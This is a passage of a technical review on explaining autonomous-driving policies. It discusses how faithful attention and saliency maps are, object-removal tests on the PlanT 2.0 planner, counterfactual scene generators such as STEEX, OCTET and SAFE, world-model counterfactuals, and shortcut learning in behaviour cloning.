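We can apply the first test to some of the driving models' maps without running anything. NVIDIA's activation maps for PilotNet would fail it for the last three layers, because the calculation leaves those layers out. Attention weights have a milder form of the same weakness. For example, PlanT 2.0 uses a final linear layer to turn its output tokens into waypoints and path points, and its attention weights don't depend on that layer.

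Failing a randomisation test is not always decisive, because the result depends on the images, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows. Guided Backprop passed when each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. Passing also proves little, because a map may change completely when the model is randomised and still highlight the wrong object when the model is trained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors. This is useful for a vehicle's perception system but doesn't show how a policy uses the objects it receives.

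### Testing the story behind a bright patch

A driving policy also differs from a classifier in that people use its maps to explain behaviour over time. The closest parallel is work on agents that learn to play video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

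In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can reach the top. When a saliency map shows a bright patch on the tunnel, a popular explanation is that the agent aims for it. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall of bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side. The bright patch did not reappear there with the same shape and strength, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle, so the explanation does not hold for tunnels in general.

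They made this change in the game's internal state and let the game draw the new image. Most perturbation maps are instead made by blurring or greying out some pixels. This produces images the game could never show, so the network's response to them may not reveal much about how it plays.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating what a highlighted region is supposed to mean as a claim that an experiment could refute. For our zebra crossing, the claim might be that the patch is on the pedestrian because the policy has learned to recognise people in its path, so it will brake for her wherever she stands in the lane. A researcher can then move her away from the stripes and check whether the car still brakes. The Breakout experiment compares maps before and after the change, but checking the braking is better, because we couldn't tell from a patch that follows the pedestrian whether she makes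 the car brake.

### Removing objects from PlanT 2.0's input

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested attention in a driving planner against such an effect on the output. They ran PlanT 2.0 in CARLA, with the traffic simulator SUMO controlling the other road users, and collected more than 80,000 scenes from two simulated towns. Each scene is a single frame. They recorded the planned speed and path, deleted one object from the input list, ran the planner again and restored the object, and repeated this for every object in range. They calculate an object's relevance as

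R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

where Δv is the change in planned speed and the ADE compares the planned paths with and without the object. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. For example, a slow car on a single-lane road might reduce the planned speed by 5 m/s without affecting the path, which gives R = 2.5. On a road with two lanes, the planner might overtake the same car at full speed, and an average path change of 3 m would give R = 2.

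The numbers 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 treats each position in its input list slightly differently, so the plan can change when the same objects appear in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set the floors at the 99th percentile. About one reordering in a hundred therefore changed the planned speed by 2 m/s or more, although nothing on the road was different. This is itself a concern for anyone who wants to rely on the planner.

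To decide which objects attention marks as relevant, the method ranks the objects by attention score and divides each score by the next one down. It flags the first object whose ratio exceeds a threshold β, along with every object above it. For example, scores of 8, 7, 2 and 1.9 give ratios of 1.14, 3.5 and 1.05. With β = 2, the method flags the top two objects, and with β = 1.1 it flags only the first. If no ratio exceeds β, it flags nothing.

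Recall is the share of relevant objects that the rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are relevant. Of the three ways of combining weights, using only the last layer gave the worst recall and precision at every threshold. Summing over all heads and layers flagged more relevant objects than rollout did, but also more irrelevant ones. The table gives the results for the sum, with recall at β = 1.1 and precision at β = 2.0, the values that gave the highest overall recall and precision respectively.

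| Measure | Straight road, one lane | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane | Intersection, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

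The table's recall and precision values use different thresholds, so no single setting achieves both for a type of road. The setting that finds 98.3% of the relevant objects on single-lane straight roads would produce more false alarms than the table suggests.

The flagging rule may be responsible for much of the low recall, about 48%, in scenes with two relevant objects. At β = 1.1, the rule flags only the first object whenever its score is more than 10% above the next, so it finds at most one of the two. Recall would be just under 50% if the rule nearly always flagged one object and that object was nearly always relevant. Flagging the top two objects in these scenes and recalculating recall would show whether attention ranks both relevant objects highly.

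The low precision on straight roads probably arises because some object always ranks first, even when none affects the plan, and any object flagged in such a scene is a false alarm. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez give a similar reason for the better precision at intersections, where more of the surrounding traffic conflicts with the car's path. The false alarms are still a problem for someone who reads the map as an explanation. About three times out of four, an engineer who investigates the one flagged object on a straight road will be examining something that barely affected the plan.

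The errors also follow a pattern, with the planner giving a lot of attention to the vehicle directly ahead whether or not it matters. In one intersection scene, the attention map highlighted a car in front that was already leaving the junction but not another that was crossing the planned path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect this comes from the training data, because the rule-based expert that PlanT 2.0 imitates sets its speed by the vehicle ahead. They did not test this by training on a different expert.

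They also compared relevance with attention in scenes where all three methods flagged every relevant object. For each of these objects, they divided its relevance by the average relevance of the irrelevant objects, and did the same with attention scores. At the 95th percentile, the relevance ratios were about ten times as large as the attention ratios. Attention is evidently spread more evenly over the scene, but the two quantities have different scales, so the factor of ten means little by itself.

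Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cover only methods that need a single run of the planner, because they want to estimate relevance while the car drives. They leave out slower methods that use gradients, including the kind of combination that worked better in Serrano and Smith's experiment. The results therefore count against three common ways of reading attention weights, but a better way may exist.

### Why the original PlanT did so well

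Renz and colleagues reported a much more favourable result for the first version of PlanT. They ran a rule-based expert in CARLA and, at each step, showed it only the vehicle to which PlanT gave the most attention. The expert still achieved 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when they showed it only the nearest vehicle.

This experiment measures whether PlanT's attention picks out the vehicle that the expert needs to know about, not whether PlanT relies on that vehicle. If PlanT gave most of its attention to a car crossing its path but planned to drive on, its attention would still get a perfect score, because the expert would brake for that car. PlanT learned to imitate this expert, so the two may often brake for the same reasons, but this is an assumption that the experiment doesn't test.

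It also leaves some false alarms unpenalized. On an open road, the expert finds no collision and keeps driving, whichever vehicle it is shown. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez count the same vehicle as an error if the rule flags it. The expert also never needs two vehicles at once, since it always brakes for a single one.

The two results are quite compatible once we allow for these differences. Attention finds the relevant object in 85% to 98% of the scenes that have only one, which is the case that matters to the expert. Renz and colleagues did not measure precision, the measure on which the later study found the worst results. The planners also differ, and the first PlanT received only vehicles and the route, so neither study shows how the other's planner would have scored.

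Renz and colleagues also ranked vehicles for PlanCNN, a convolutional planner without attention, by removing one vehicle at a time and measuring the change in the planned waypoints. With this ranking, the expert achieved 82.8% of its normal score. This result does not establish that attention is better than removal, because PlanCNN is a different planner and may respond to the wrong vehicles. If so, the removal ranking would score low even though it correctly described PlanCNN. A fair comparison would need both rankings from the same planner.

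According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, another study compared PlanT's attention with the objects people had marked as important for safety, and again found good agreement. This is evidence that the attention map is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

### What removing one object can miss

The study of PlanT 2.0 judges attention maps by whether removing an object changes the planned speed, so its figures are only as accurate as that test. Suppose two pedestrians are on the crossing and the car would stop for either of them. The planned speed is 0. If we remove one pedestrian, the car still stops for the other, so Δv is 0 and the removed pedestrian counts as irrelevant. The same happens if we remove only the other pedestrian. Yet if we removed both, the planned speed might rise to 8 m/s, four times the noise floor. An attention map that highlighted both pedestrians would correctly show what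 stops the car, but the study would count two false alarms.

This is the same problem as with the policy that brakes for either a pedestrian or the stripes. It is probably common in traffic, because a car approaching a queue would have to slow down even without the last vehicle in it. Removal works well in the opposite case, where objects affect the plan only in combination. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show a scene in which two slow vehicles block both lanes. Removing either one opens a lane, so both correctly count as relevant.

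One remedy is to remove objects in pairs, which takes 190 extra runs in a scene with 20 objects. A more thorough one is to calculate each object's Shapley value, its average effect over all the orders in which the objects could be added to the scene. Whichever pedestrian is added first lowers the speed by 8 m/s and the other has no effect, so each gets a value of 4 m/s. An exact calculation for 20 objects takes more than a million runs, one for every possible subset, so researchers usually approximate it. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez report only single removals, so we can't tell how many of their false alarms are of this kind.

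The noise floors are also high compared with many sensible reactions to other road users. Suppose a cyclist makes the planner slow by 1.5 m/s and shift its path by 1 m on average. Then R is the larger of 0.75 and 0.67, so the cyclist counts as irrelevant. If attention flags the cyclist, that counts as a false alarm, even though a passenger would notice the car slowing and moving aside. Precision would very likely be higher with lower floors. A researcher could lower them without letting in more noise by averaging the plan over many orderings of the list, both with and without the object.

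Noise can also lower the recall measured for attention. If removing an object disturbed the order of the list as much as a random reordering does, about 1% of removals would exceed the speed floor by chance. In scenes with 20 objects, an average of one object per five scenes would be wrongly counted as relevant, and we could hardly expect attention to identify it. The real rate is probably lower, because deleting one object leaves the others in the same order.

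These problems affect the precision figures most. Recall at intersections is stronger evidence against relying on attention. In scenes with one relevant object, the sum missed it about 15% of the time, even at its most sensitive setting. Some of the missed objects may be noise, but the car crossing the junction clearly wasn't. An attention map can therefore suggest which objects to investigate, but an assessor can't conclude from a dim patch that the policy ignores an object.

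### What is known about camera images

For policies that take pixels as input, researchers often use deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, they gradually mask the image, starting with the regions that a map ranks highest, and measure how quickly the output changes. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred image, reveal the regions in the same order, and measure how quickly the original output returns. If the map is faithful, the output should change quickly in both tests.

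*Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) reports a deletion test on three driving networks. Two were recurrent (LRCN-18 and LRCN-50, with 18- and 50-layer image encoders), and the third was a three-dimensional convolutional network that processes the frames together. Each network used two consecutive camera images to predict whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. The dataset contained 500 such pairs. The researchers compared three kinds of saliency map with an object-level method, which masks each vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light in turn and ranks the objects by how much the prediction changes.

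They masked increasing shares of the image, from 1% to 60%, and plotted how similar the predictions remained to the original ones. The table gives the area under this curve, and a lower value means the predictions changed sooner.

| Network | Object masking | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.9 | 32.0 | 41.1 | 44.3 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
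| 3D-CNN | 33.4 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 39.4 |

Object masking came first for all three networks, but it had an advantage because it ranks objects by the effect of masking them, which is also what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this alignment. The results for the other methods may be more informative. Integrated gradients did far better than Grad-CAM on the first network and slightly worse on the third, so a good result for one kind of map on one network doesn't carry over to another. There is also no comparison with masking random areas, which would show how much of the change comes simply from covering part of the image.

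Five people with driving licences also rated the maps from 1 to 5. The object-level maps averaged between 3.5 and 4.2, depending on the network, and the saliency maps between 2.7 and 3.4. In another part of the study, participants saw more and more of an image, most important regions first, and said which actions were possible. This resembles an insertion test, but with a person in place of the network. It measures plausibility, because it checks whether the highlighted regions are enough for a human driver.

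This comparison did not include attention maps. The main pixel-level evidence on them is still Kim and Canny's 2017 masking experiment, in which more than half of the bright blobs had no effect on the predicted steering angle. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) studies a newer kind of model, using counterfactuals to identify the most influential features and attention-based methods to quantify their contributions. Given the results for PlanT 2.0, it seems safer to do the reverse, using attention to find candidate features and interventions to measure their effects.

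These studies lack a camera-based counterpart to the experiment on PlanT 2.0. A researcher would take a recent transformer policy that drives from images, remove each pedestrian or vehicle from the scene, and check whether the attention weights had predicted the change in the plan. Vision-language-action models need the same test. The test is much harder with images than with a list of objects, because the edited image has to show a believable stretch of road where the pedestrian or vehicle was.

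## How are counterfactual driving scenes made, and when are they valid?

Researchers usually make counterfactual scenes for camera-based models with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, because changing the pixels directly tends to produce faint noise that flips the decision without showing why. An edited scene is good evidence if nothing else in it changed, the scene could occur in reality, flaws in the generated image did not affect the decision, and other road users behave as they would in that situation. None of the methods below meets all of these conditions, and the best-known ones explain small classifiers that label a photograph with the permitted actions, not policies that plan a path.

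### Searching for the smallest meaningful change

In the PlanT 2.0 experiments, the researchers chose an edit and measured its effect on the plan. To make a counterfactual explanation, a researcher instead chooses a different decision, and an algorithm searches for the smallest meaningful change to the scene that would produce that decision. A change is meaningful if a person can recognise and describe it. If the car stopped at our crossing, the algorithm searches for the most similar scene in which the car would have driven on.

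The usual objective, as Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, write it, is to find the image x that minimises

L_decision(M(x), y) + λ L_dist(x₀, x)

Here M is the decision model, x₀ is the original image and y is the decision we want. The first term is large when the model's output is far from y, and the second grows as x moves away from x₀. The weight λ balances the two terms. If λ is high, the search stays close to the original image but may fail to flip the decision. If λ is low, the decision nearly always flips, but the image may change more than necessary.

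When the search can change any pixel, it tends to find an adversarial example, an image with an imperceptible pattern that changes the model's output. A simple model shows why. An image of 512 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 393,216 numbers. Suppose the model multiplies each by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and brakes if the total is above a threshold. We can compare two ways of lowering the total:

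| Change to the image | Numbers changed | Size of each change | Largest possible drop in the total | Squared distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise everywhere | 393,216 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 39 |
| Painting out a pedestrian (40 by 100 pixels) | 12,000 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 1,080 |

The search will select the noise because it lowers the total more and counts as a much smaller change. Unlike this network, real networks are not linear, but they have the same weakness.

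Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and they locate the difference in what the change means. The objective above has no term for meaning. Researchers therefore restrict the images that the search can reach, using a generator G that turns a fairly short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a realistic image. The search then looks for the code that minimises

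L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ L_dist(z₀, z)

where G(z₀) is the generator's best reproduction of the original. A generator trained on street scenes can easily change the colour of a traffic light, but it has difficulty producing precise pixel noise.

### Repainting a scene with STEEX

STEEX applies this idea while keeping every object in its place. It works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network labels each pixel with one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree.
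2. An encoder summarises the appearance of each class in a separate code.
3. A generator rebuilds the image from the label map and the codes.
4. The search adjusts the codes in 100 small steps and leaves the label map alone.

The decision model is a classifier that labels a single image "move forward" or "stop/slow down". It was trained on BDD-OIA, a set of 20,000 scenes from the BDD100k driving dataset, annotated with the actions possible in each. STEEX flipped the decision in more than 99.5% of cases. Jacob and colleagues measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. STEEX scored 58.8, compared with 141.6 for an earlier method. Another earlier method produced almost uniformly grey images. On face portraits STEEX scored between 10 and 27, which suggests that street scenes are much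 harder to generate.

A user can also restrict the search to chosen classes. In one scene, the unrestricted search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, so it was unclear whether both changes were necessary. When Jacob and colleagues let only the traffic light change, the model's decision still changed to "move forward", even though the stopped car was blocking the way.

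When the search was restricted to buildings, green gleams on the façades flipped the decision to "move forward", and red ones flipped it to "stop". The classifier may have learned to treat a coloured glow anywhere as a traffic light. Alternatively, the search may have found an adversarial pattern that the generator can draw. The high success rate doesn't help us decide between these explanations, because the search is designed to find whatever flips the decision. Photographs of real streets with green and red shop signs would be a better test.

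Jacob and colleagues ran one test where they knew the right answer, but it used faces rather than driving scenes. They trained three classifiers to judge whether a person looks young, and gave each one only the top, middle or bottom of the picture. STEEX changed hats and hair more for the first classifier than for the other two, noses, glasses and eyes more for the second, and necks and clothing more for the third. The explanations therefore depended on what each classifier could use.

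Because the label map is fixed, STEEX could change the clothes of the pedestrian at our crossing but couldn't move her off the stripes. It also uses one code for all the cars in an image, so it can't switch off one car's brake lights without affecting the others.

### Moving objects with OCTET

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) overcomes both restrictions with a generator that builds each scene from 40 "blobs". Each blob is an ellipse with five numbers for its position, size, shape and angle, and a style vector for its appearance. The generator learned from BDD100k images without labels, and some blobs came to represent particular things, such as a car in the middle of the road. A blob disappears when its size falls to zero or below, so the search can add and remove objects as well as move them.

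If φₖ stands for the spatial numbers of blob k, ψₖ for its style, and a superscript 0 for the original values, the distance is

L_dist = Σₖ (‖φₖ − φₖ⁰‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ⁰‖₁)

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute differences, whereas STEEX uses squared differences. Suppose moving one car by 1 unit would flip the decision, and so would moving two cars by half a unit each. Squared differences give distances of 1 and 0.5, so the search would move both cars. Absolute differences give 1 in both cases, so spreading the change over several objects has no advantage. Using absolute differences therefore helps keep the number of edited objects small, which makes the explanation easier to read.

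The decision model is again a small classifier, a DenseNet trained on BDD-OIA, here with separate yes-or-no labels for moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. When OCTET could change both position and style, its edits showed that the distance to the car in front affects the labels for moving forward and stopping. When it could change only style, it altered the brake lights instead. Both features influence the classifier, but a counterfactual explanation can reveal only the influence of features the generator can edit, so a developer who used only the second version would have missed the effect of distance.

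Zemni and colleagues also restricted the search to particular blobs. In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, yet the classifier did not predict "stop". Moving that car closer and making its lights clearer flipped the decision. So did adding a different car with its brake lights on, a result the researchers had not expected and thought worth investigating.

Before OCTET can edit a photograph, it has to find blobs that reproduce the image, and the reproduction is imperfect. The supplement to *OCTET* reports that the classifier gave the same decision for the photograph and its reproduction in 91.3% of images. In the other 8.7%, the decision had changed before the search for an explanation began. Agreement fell to 73.0% when Zemni and colleagues left out a term that preserves the classifier's internal features. STEEX's reproductions are imperfect too, and sometimes lose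 lane lines and brake lights, which can matter to the decision.

Most of the visible difference between a photograph and its OCTET counterfactual also comes from the reproduction, so anyone comparing the two may notice a difference that had nothing to do with the flip in the model's decision. It would be safer to compare the edited image with the unedited reproduction, and to discard cases where the reproduction alone changed the decision.

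### Can people learn from these explanations?

*OCTET* includes a user study with 40 volunteers who were familiar with deep learning. The classifier in the study judged whether the car could turn right, and the researchers had deliberately made it flawed, so that cars on the left side of the road could also affect its answer. Every participant saw 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and half also saw a counterfactual explanation for each image. All of them then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new images without explanations.

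| Group | Participants | Correct predictions | Mentioned "left" when describing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterfactuals | 20 | 70% | 65% |
| Without | 20 | 52.5% | 0% |

The difference in correct predictions is statistically significant (p = 0.0028). The 12 images contained equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, so a participant who always judged correctly whether the car could turn right, and assumed the classifier would agree, would have scored 50%. The group without explanations scored barely above 50%, so the advantage of the group with explanations probably reflects knowledge of the classifier rather than of driving.

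Counting the word "left" is a crude way to tell whether someone spotted the flaw, but 13 people against none is a large gap. Still, seven of the 20 people who saw the explanations did not mention it. The study had no group that saw saliency maps, so it shows that these counterfactuals are better than no explanation, but not that they are better than saliency maps.

### Steering the edits by saliency

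Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object to letting users choose which features to edit, because a smaller change might exist somewhere else. Instead, they train a generator that receives the image, a Grad-CAM saliency map s and the desired decision, and produces the edited image x′ in a single pass. One term in its training penalises changes outside the bright parts of the map:

L_fuse = ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁

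The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so changing a pixel with a saliency of 0.9 incurs a tenth of the penalty for the same change to a pixel with a saliency of 0. If the saliency map misses something the model relies on, training discourages SAFE from editing it.

The decision model was a ResNet50 classifier for going or stopping, trained on BDD-OIA, and the images were only 128 by 256 pixels. SAFE flipped 93.8% of decisions, compared with 56.4% for StarGAN and 55.1% for AttentionGAN, two general-purpose image-translation networks. The abstract claims that SAFE also keeps the image closer to the original, but in the paper's results AttentionGAN had a smaller average pixel change (0.009 against 0.021). The smaller change is not much of an advantage, since AttentionGAN's edits failed to flip the decision almost half the time.

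The paper also reports a much better FID for SAFE (28) than for STEEX (61) and OCTET (55). We can learn little from this comparison, because the STEEX and OCTET figures come from their own papers, which used larger images and a different classifier.

In one example, SAFE changed "stop" to "go" by fading out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turning a street sign into a green traffic light. Because it made all three edits at once, we can't tell whether the pedestrian mattered. Samadi and colleagues treat the location of such edits as a sign that the classifier has learned to focus on relevant features. That reasoning is circular, because the training penalty pushes the edits towards the highlighted regions. The flipped decision is evidence that the edits together were enough to change it, but their location adds no further evidence.

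### From labels to plans

All three methods explain a classifier that labels a single still image. When the output is a trajectory, there is often no obvious decision to flip. In principle we could replace the decision loss with the squared difference between the planned speed and a target speed, such as zero. *OCTET* makes a similar change when it searches for a scene that would make a segmentation network output a different map of the drivable road. The search changed lane markings and moved vehicles. For example, the network labeled a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line.

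The input is the larger difficulty because many planners use several cameras and a sequence of frames, so an edited pedestrian has to look right from every angle and move naturally between frames. Driving world models, which generate video of how a drive might continue, are natural candidates for making these edits. Some also generate a plan along with the video, but the two may not always match.

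In *Is Energy Guidance All You Need?*, Su, Diermeyer and Lienkamp (2026) used a world model built on the video generator Open-Sora 2.0. While the model was generating its output, they pushed its plan towards braking, as if there were a slow vehicle ahead. Over 35 clips, the plans ended an average of 1.3 m from the braking target, compared with 13.6 m without the push. But the motion in the video changed by only about 2% or less, which is within the variation between clips, so the scene kept moving past the camera at about the same speed even though the plan was to brake.

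Su and colleagues suspect the cause is that their version bypasses 38 network blocks where the video and the plan would normally mix. They have not yet tested a repaired version. Until someone does, generating a scene and a plan together does not guarantee that the scene shows the plan's consequences.

### Three levels of causal question

The word "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning in the theory of causation than it does in most work on explanations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, which we can apply to our crossing:

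- Association: in recordings of cars that accelerate towards a crossing, how often does a pedestrian step out?
- Intervention: if we made a car accelerate towards a crossing like this one, what would be likely to happen?
- Counterfactual: in this recorded drive, a pedestrian stepped out and the car braked. What would have happened if it had accelerated?

In general, information at one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. A counterfactual differs from an intervention in that it concerns a particular drive whose outcome we already know. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Abduction uses everything we observed, including the outcome, to infer the state of the world at the time. Action replaces what the car did with the alternative. Prediction then works out what would have followed in that same world.

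For the classifiers above, abduction is trivial. The image is the model's whole input, so we can run the model on an edited image to find out exactly what it would have output. We can only doubt whether the edited image represents the scene we intended. For a policy that remembers earlier frames, we would have to edit or replay those as well. To determine whether the car would have hit the pedestrian, however, we need the state of the world, including things the camera had not yet seen when the car's action changed.

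### How a world model can lose a car

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the usual way of querying a world model skips abduction. The user provides an alternative action a′ and the history H, the video up to the moment of interest, and the model generates a continuation Y. The query leaves out F⁺, the recording of what happened next. Still, developers have described the results as counterfactual, including those of Vista, one of the models in the study.

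If w is the state of the world, the usual query gives

p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

while a true counterfactual needs

p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw

The formulas differ only in what we use to infer w. Suppose a red car is waiting out of sight in a side street, and in the recording it pulls out half a second after the history ends. Given only the history, the chance of a car emerging might be 10%, so a perfect world model would show one in about 10% of its videos. The other 90% would be plausible but wrong about this drive. Once we have seen the recording, the probability is 100%, and every video should include the red car.

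On real roads nobody can record what would have happened, so Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark in CARLA, where they could run the same world again. It has 186 cases from three towns. In 60 of them a vehicle emerges from a side street, in 45 the vehicle ahead cuts in, and in 81 the vehicle ahead brakes. Each case begins with 1.5 seconds of history, and the world model has to predict the next second. The researchers recorded three versions of that second:

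- the original drive, in which the event happens
- the true counterfactual P, in which the event happens but the car accelerates, slows down or stops
- an event-free version U, in which the car moves as in P but the other vehicle never makes its manoeuvre.

They then measured whether a generated video Ŷ was closer to P or to U. Let s be the similarity between two videos according to an image-recognition network, and let Δ(Ŷ) = s(Ŷ, P) − s(Ŷ, U). The recovered fraction is

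Rec = (Δ(Ŷ) − Δ(U)) / (Δ(P) − Δ(U))

The recovered fraction is 0 for a video identical to U, 1 for one identical to P, and 0.5 for one equally similar to both. Suppose P and U have a similarity of 0.90, so Δ(P) is 0.10 and Δ(U) is −0.10. A generated video with a similarity of 0.91 to P and 0.95 to U has Δ = −0.04, which gives a recovered fraction of 0.3.

The researchers tested Vista, a diffusion model, and DrivingWorld, which generates video as a sequence of tokens. They also built a fix that supplies the missing evidence. It estimates the distance to everything in the recorded continuation, converts the frames into coloured 3D points, and works out how those points would look from the car's new position. The world model fills in whatever the recording did not show. Neither model needs retraining. The table gives the recovered fractions, measured with the image network DINOv2 and averaged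 over five runs.

| Event | Vista, usual query | Vista, with fix | DrivingWorld, usual query | DrivingWorld, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emerges from side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

A second image network, CLIP, gave similar overall results, with a rise from 0.33 to 0.65 for Vista and from 0.24 to 0.64 for DrivingWorld. The side-street cases are the clearest test, because the event first appears in the recording after the history ends. In the braking cases, the vehicle ahead is already visible and looks larger whenever the car behind it accelerates, which is easy to mistake for braking.

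The low scores for the usual query are unsurprising, since neither model had any information about whether the vehicle would emerge. The comparison therefore measures how much the missing evidence matters, not which method is better given the same information. Both models also learned from footage that looks different from CARLA's graphics, which may have lowered their scores. Moving the recorded pixels to the new viewpoint accounted for nearly all of the improvement, bringing scores to 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld before the world model filled any gaps. The event appears in the new scene because the method copies it from the recording, while the world model mainly makes the picture look better.

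In one control experiment, the researchers took the evidence from a different drive with a similar event, and the recovered fraction was still 0.62 for Vista and 0.64 for DrivingWorld. A high recovered fraction therefore doesn't prove that a video shows the right vehicle in the right street. A separate measure of visual difference more than doubled for both models, which did reveal the mismatch.

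### When is an edited scene valid evidence?

We can now compare the methods on the four conditions. The last row describes what Zhang and colleagues did to obtain their true counterfactuals.

| Method | Only the intended element changes | The edit is physically possible | Image flaws don't drive the response | Other road users react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | Partly: objects stay in place, but a whole class changes appearance | Usually, since nothing moves | Uncertain: reproductions can lose lines and brake lights | No |
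| OCTET | Partly: users can target one object, but the reproduction alters the whole image | Not guaranteed: no rule limits where objects go | Not always: reproduction alone changed 8.7% of decisions | No |
| SAFE | No: it may edit several objects at once | Not guaranteed: a sign became a traffic light | Uncertain | No |
| World model, usual query | No: it may lose recorded events | Not guaranteed | Uncertain | Possibly, but they may not be the recorded ones |
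| World model with the fix | Mostly, where the recording shows the scene | Depends on the chosen action | Uncertain: some seams remain | No: they repeat what they did |
| Running CARLA again | Yes, apart from small rendering differences | Depends on the chosen action | Yes, as no generator is involved | Not in this benchmark: they follow a script |

Even scenes made in a simulator can be physically impossible. In the benchmark's full-stop cases, the car halts from one frame to the next, which no real car could do. This matters little when the only question is whether the red car still appears, but it would matter to an investigator asking whether braking could have prevented a crash.

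The scripted traffic is reasonable for a one-second prediction, since drivers take about that long to react, but it becomes less reasonable over longer periods. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped walking if the car had slowed down, but who keeps walking in the edited video because she did so in the recording. Their benchmark has no results for pedestrians because they had collected only ten such cases.

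The first and last conditions can also conflict. Suppose another car has stopped at our crossing to let the pedestrian pass. If we remove only the pedestrian, that car no longer has a reason to be stopped. Our policy may still brake, because a car stopped at a crossing is a good sign that someone is about to walk out from behind it. If we also let the other car drive on, the scene is more natural, but we no longer know which of the two changes affected the policy.

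To find out what information a policy uses, a researcher should leave the other road users as they were, even if the resulting scene looks slightly odd. But the researcher has to let them react when testing whether the policy would have driven safely. If a study reports only "we removed the pedestrian", readers can't tell which of these questions it answers.

Image flaws are easier to check for. A researcher can remove the pedestrian with editing software and then put her back with the same software. If the policy reacts differently to this restored scene than to the original, the editing itself is affecting the decision. Another control is to edit an empty patch of pavement of the same size.

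## What do interventions reveal about shortcuts in driving policies?

Researchers who change a driving policy's input, or switch off part of the network, have found shortcuts even in policies with excellent benchmark scores. Many of these shortcuts depend on the car's own earlier behaviour, such as its speed or the direction it is facing. Interventions are less good at showing whether a response is a mistake, because that depends on what ought to matter in the scene, which researchers have to determine separately.

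### The light on the dashboard

De Haan and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the network given the unmasked images drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

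That rule can look almost perfect on recordings. Suppose there are ten frames per second, the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on makes two mistakes a minute, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops, so it is right in 598 of 600 frames, or 99.7%. Once the policy controls the car, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and turns on only after the policy brakes.

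The added information made the policy worse because braking turns the light on, not the other way around. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well. That connection depends on a driver who brakes for other reasons, such as a pedestrian, and it disappears when the policy takes over.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five simple tasks: two control problems (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. In Pong, the policy with the number had a lower prediction error than the one without it, but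 scored lower when it played.

De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. The number of collisions varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this failure the copycat problem and describes it as widespread among policies that receive past observations. It also notes that de Haan and colleagues ran their own experiments in simplified environments to which they had added the misleading feature.

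### Identifying the cause by letting policies act

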